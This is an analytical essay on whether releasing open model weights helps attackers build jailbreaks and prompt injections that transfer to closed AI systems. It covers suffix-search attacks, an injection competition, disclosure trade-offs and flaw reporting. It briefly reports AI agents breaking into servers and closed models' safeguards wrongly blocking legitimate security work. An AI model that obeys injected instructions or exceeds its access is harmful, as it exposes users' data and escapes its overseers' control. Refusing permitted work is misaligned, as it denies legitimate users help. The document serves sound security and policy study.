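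Safeguard classifiers are the clearest case of closed developers building their own defences. Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers, OpenAI runs a classifier on inputs to GPT-5, and Google sells Model Armor as a proprietary product. Open-weight classifiers do the same job, but this doesn't show that the companies copied them. Google DeepMind tried ShieldGemma, an open-weight classifier from Google, as a guard for Gemini 1.5. It caught most injections developed directly on Gemini but also flagged too many harmless emails, possibly because those emails were spam. The team concluded that a classifier would need training on prompt injection specifically.

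Companies may not disclose all the open-model research they use, because describing a defence helps attackers adapt to it. None of the studies of circuit breakers, suffix dominance or draft models discussed here documents their use in a closed product. The closest link to closed products is through people and data. Employees of three closed developers helped to break the twelve defences, and presumably took the lessons back to their employers. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer in their competition the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones. To test whether the open-model attacks improve its defences, a developer could train one version of its model with them and another without, then run new adaptive attacks on both.

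## The arguments over open release and publication

A developer decides whether to release a model's weights, and a researcher who finds an attack with those weights decides whether to publish it. The two decisions give attackers different things, though people often argue about them as if they were one. Weights let a skilled attacker search for new attacks in private for as long as they keep a copy. Even a novice can use a published attack, but the company whose system it works on can often block it.

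### The case that open weights arm attackers

Any open release lets people misuse the released model itself. The argument about transfer goes further, because it holds that the release also endangers closed systems built by other companies. It needs four claims:

1. Weights make attacks cheaper to find.
2. The attacks also work on closed systems.
3. Attackers use them in preference to other methods.
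4. Closed developers can't repair the flaw as fast as the attacks spread.

All four have to hold to a substantial degree. An attack that nobody needs does little harm, however well it transfers.

Open weights may save an attacker less work than the 2023 experiment suggested, since gradients added little in the injection tests by Hofer and colleagues, and searching directly on GPT-5 worked better than transfer. The bigger benefit may be secrecy, which matters most to attackers whom the target's developer would otherwise notice and ban.

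How often the attacks then work on closed systems varies widely by system. Measured success rates range from almost zero for injections against Claude to 70% for one set of jailbreaks against GPT-5. People who worry about transfer reply that low rates are still dangerous for agents, which may process thousands of outside inputs a day, as Dziemian and colleagues point out. If an injection works on one assistant in 200 and an attacker emails it to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail, about 50 attacks should succeed, unless a filter starts blocking the message first.

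The claim about attackers' preferences has the least evidence, since abusers in the published cases used simpler methods. Companies may have missed less noticeable abuse, though. The argument would also work with a weaker claim, that some attackers have no other method. This is plausible for someone who wants to hijack a company's internal assistant, but much less plausible for most jailbreakers.

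The evidence on transfer weakens the argument that releasing model weights endangers closed systems. Attackers need transfer most for prompt injection, but injections developed on open models have rarely worked on the best-defended closed systems. Jailbreaks have transferred better, but jailbreakers have easier methods. The argument is strongest for injections against closed systems with weaker defences.

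Zou and colleagues doubted that anyone could adequately fix the underlying weakness. In image recognition, they noted, the best defences against adversarial examples need a lot of computing power, make models less accurate and usually stop only a narrow class of attack, so hardly anyone uses them. A defender of open release can answer that a closed developer only has to make attacks harder, not impossible, and that direct attacks now take expert testers much longer. But the extra time may not apply to an attacker who searches for attacks on his own copy of an open model.

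### The case that open weights help defenders

The argument for open release depends on three claims: outsiders need model weights to study how safeguards fail, their findings are used to protect closed systems, and closed developers would not have produced or shared the same knowledge themselves.

Researchers have broken most published defences without using the weights, by sending inputs and reading outputs. Explaining why a defence broke is harder and can require access to the model's internals. Ben-Tov and colleagues could show how a suffix takes over a model's reply only because they could block attention inside the model, which no closed developer lets the public do.

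A closed developer could give selected researchers this kind of access under contract. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers such alternatives. However, the developer would choose who studies the model and could end the arrangement after an embarrassing result, whereas anyone can study Llama without Meta approving the project.

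Defenders may also need open models for work that closed models block. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit. The company used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. This is a strong example of defenders benefiting from open weights, although it doesn't involve studying how jailbreaks work.

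There is little evidence that closed systems draw on this research, partly because companies rarely disclose which published defences they use. Companies also benefit from knowing which defences fail. A company that has read how adaptive attacks beat twelve defences can avoid relying on any of the twelve alone, but outsiders could not detect this benefit.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) raises a good objection to the claim about what closed developers would have done without outsiders. It notes that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies with many AI researchers, and that in those cases the companies are the most likely to discover a relevant insight independently. Two of the six researchers behind the 2023 attack worked at such a company, Google DeepMind.

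A company that discovers a flaw doesn't have to tell anyone. If it finds that a kind of attack works on its own model and probably on its competitors' models, it can fix its own and leave the others exposed. Some companies do publish their findings, though outsiders can't tell how much they hold back. Google, for example, reported its tests on Gemini in detail, including the attacks that still worked.

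### What the policy documents argue

Seger and colleagues took one of the more cautious positions in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, recommending that developers not release the weights of some highly capable models, at least initially. GovAI's summary of the report lists outside oversight, faster progress and less centralised control among the benefits of release, and weighs them against a growing potential for misuse.

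Months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the debate lacked a proper comparison. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, and found that existing research could not establish it for misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Their framework has six steps, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024):

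1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that would exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Analyse how hard it is to defend against this added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The framework fits transfer attacks well. The threat might be an attacker who wants a company's email assistant to forward confidential messages, and the existing risk is what the attacker could achieve by writing injections by hand or testing them on a similar product. The fourth step would need an experiment that gives equally skilled attackers the same time and the same closed target, but gives only half of them an open surrogate. The comparison on GPT-5 by Hofer and colleagues came closest to this, although it also changed the kind of search. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports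 that, two years after Kapoor and colleagues' paper, most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with such baselines. It recommends the strictest checks for releases that exceed the best closed models.

A marginal comparison also depends on how many releases it covers. Vicuna and many versions of Qwen are already public, so almost any developer could truthfully say that one more open model adds little. Together, a hundred such releases could still give attackers the varied surrogates that seemed to help in 2023. Shevlane and Dafoe reject comparing research publications one at a time. They think a researcher should ask which decision he would want the whole field to adopt. The same question makes sense for releasing weights.

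The most prominent defence of open weights is an open letter from July 2026. It appeared just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best US models at a fraction of their cost, and while the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* reports 25 signatories on the first day and 77 soon after. The copy that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

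The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of released weights and can hardly trace modified versions. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also compare open weights to open-source software, which many teams inspect and improve.

Open release helps many teams find flaws in a model, but it helps them much less to fix those flaws, so the comparison with open-source software only partly holds. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can usually see the faulty lines, correct them and send the correction to every user. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can't identify which of the model's billions of weights are at fault. Retraining may reduce the problem, but anyone who downloaded the old version can keep it, and attackers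 have good reason to do so.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later that his company had never called for a ban. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

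The letter and the reply are both about misuse of the open models themselves. Neither mentions attacks that transfer to closed systems, although Amodei's company would bear some of that risk. Officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese models by US companies, but it wouldn't reduce the risk of transferred attacks. An attacker only needs a copy of the model and, as Amodei notes in his argument against the ban, is unlikely to work for a law-abiding US business.

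Both sides have money at stake. Open models could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia, a leading signatory, as Shepard (2026) notes in *Fortune*. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if open competitors disappeared. But Google and OpenAI depend on the same business and still signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Views within OpenAI differed. A week before the letter, Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had called open models ungovernable after release. He thought the US government didn't need to ban Chinese open models because it could create enough regulatory risk to make companies avoid them, according to LeMagIT.

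### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Researchers had a similar dispute in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly warn the software's maker, wait for a fix and then publish. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that holding it back was pointless.

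Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing vulnerabilities works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users automatically. Publication tends to favour attackers when these conditions don't hold. In 2003, for example, a researcher explained how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

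Researchers can weigh how much publishing an attack would help attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the attack anyway or lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. These effects differ between publishing a single working suffix and publishing a method like GCG, which generates new ones.

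| Question | One working suffix | The search method, with code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Only by running a search of their own | Skilled teams probably would |
| Who can use it? | Anyone who can paste text | People with some programming skill and suitable hardware |
| Is there a fix? | The developer can block the string | Only partial ones |
| How does the fix reach users? | At once on a closed service, but not on downloaded copies | Through each new filter or model version |

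Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to favour attackers more often than software research does, mainly because AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. This reason doesn't apply to most jailbreaks, which exploit a digital system that one company controls. The developer of a closed model can deploy a fix as quickly as a website can, but no complete fix exists, so jailbreaks fall somewhere between software flaws and the master key.

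Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. They defended full publication by arguing that the technique was straightforward, that similar methods had already appeared, and that "any dedicated team" would discover it. They also thought publication would add little harm for the time being, since handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread. They avoided quoting complete suffixes when discussing how the suffixes were worded, but they released the code, which lets others generate more.

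The argument that any dedicated team could find the method is weaker than it looks, because most attackers are not dedicated teams and the released code helped the less skilled ones. It also implies that publication had less benefit, since the safety staff of a large AI company could have found the method too and would have learned less from the paper. The most valuable part of the paper was probably its warning that strings found on small open models worked on commercial chatbots, and the researchers could have published that without the code. But other academics would then have found it harder to check the result and develop defences against it.

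Zou and colleagues also expected the risk to grow as AI systems began to act on their own, which they now do. The organisers of the 2026 injection competition were more careful. They published their testing software and 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL but had failed on every closed model. They withheld the rest of the 2,679 attacks, though outside researchers can ask them to run evaluations on the full set. They described the most widely effective attack templates only in general terms, but ranked 27 strategies by success rate and printed examples of the top three.

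Under the organisers' rule for sharing data, developers received no attacks on their competitors' closed models, although the attacks that worked against Claude Opus 4.5 transferred best. OpenAI could probably have learned more from those attacks than from the whole Qwen collection. The British and American government institutes have the full data and could tell a company which of its competitors' vulnerabilities it shares.

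Publishing only the attacks that fail on closed systems protects the users of those systems, but not people who run Qwen3 VL. Alibaba can't patch their copies.

Publishing defences can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a model that writes fake news and can also detect it. When its developers removed the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. The same worry applies to open-weight safeguard classifiers.

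### Reporting a flaw that several companies share

A researcher who wants to warn everyone affected by a transferable attack has to contact each company separately. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients don't share reports with other groups by default. Some researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

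The reporting forms differ widely. One of OpenAI's has 7 fields, while the one from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous reports. Google's security programme distinguishes four categories of prompt attack, accepts reports on three, and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. The forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each cover only that company's systems. Someone who develops a jailbreak on Qwen and suspects that it also works on Claude therefore can't easily report it without first trying it on Claude, which could get their account banned.

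The researchers' form, also called FLARE-AI, can send one report to several developers, security organisations and incident databases. They refined it between June and August 2025 with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Reporters can send their reports on or just download them.

This would have saved Zou and colleagues some correspondence, but sharing an attack quickly has drawbacks when there is no complete fix. Each extra recipient could leak the attack, and if companies can only reduce a flaw, there is no obvious date to end secrecy. Companies also don't have to act on a report. The security company Mindgard told Moonshot that it had jailbroken Kimi K2.6 and had received no reply by the time CBS News published its account. Even if it had acted, Moonshot could have protected only its own service and later versions. Developers of closed systems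 with the same weakness might have made better use of the report.

### Who bears the cost

If Alibaba releases a new Qwen model and an attacker uses it to develop a prompt injection that hijacks assistants built on Gemini, Alibaba gets the customers and goodwill that come with a free model, while Google and its customers suffer the damage. Economists call harm that falls on people outside the decision an externality. A company has little commercial reason to reduce such harm, even if it takes safety seriously in its own products.

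Outside scrutiny doesn't remove this problem, because it mostly begins after the release. By then, the weights are permanently available, and researchers' findings can improve only later versions and other companies' systems. Only the developer's safety work before release can protect every copy.

Outside scrutiny also costs money, and the developer often isn't the one paying. A US defence research agency and the National Science Foundation helped to fund the 2023 attack on Vicuna and other models, and a non-profit provided the computing power. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition in which participants attacked models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but the organisers do not name any of those three companies as collaborators. A developer that releases weights and leaves the testing to the public therefore passes on the cost of testing as well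 as the consequences of failures.

More safety work by an open model's developer may do little to protect other developers' systems. If the competition's results carry over, attackers would find fewer attacks that work on a hard-to-break open model, but those attacks would be more useful against other systems. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

OpenAI, Google and Meta release some models openly and keep others closed. This should make them more careful about open releases, because an attack developed on their open model might work on their own closed ones. They can also study transfer better than anyone else, since they have the weights of both kinds of model. Google has already done this on a small scale by testing injections developed on Gemma 2 against Gemini 1.5 Pro. But an open release can expose other companies' models too. Jailbreaks developed on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B worked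 as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on GPT-5. If that result is roughly right, OpenAI's decision to release the model exposed Google about as much as it exposed OpenAI.

Developers such as Moonshot release the weights of their main models, so they have no separate closed model that a transferred attack could reach. They may still care about their reputation or fear regulation, and Moonshot did remove hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That removal limits what the model can do for its users, but it doesn't make the model a worse surrogate for developing attacks on closed models.

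Anthropic is in the opposite position. It keeps its main models closed, so it bears the risk from other companies' releases without creating a comparable risk for them. It also benefits from research on open models, including work by academics it doesn't pay. Its own contributions partly balance this. Its staff help test published defences, and Amodei mentions work with the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer.

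Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would cover dangerous capabilities and alignment, which are risks from the tested model itself. It wouldn't measure the risk to other companies unless the testers added a transfer test. They could put equal effort into developing attacks on the new model and the best existing open model, try both sets on several closed systems, and compare the success rates. They would have to do this before the release, while the developer could still cancel it, and they would need the closed companies' permission.
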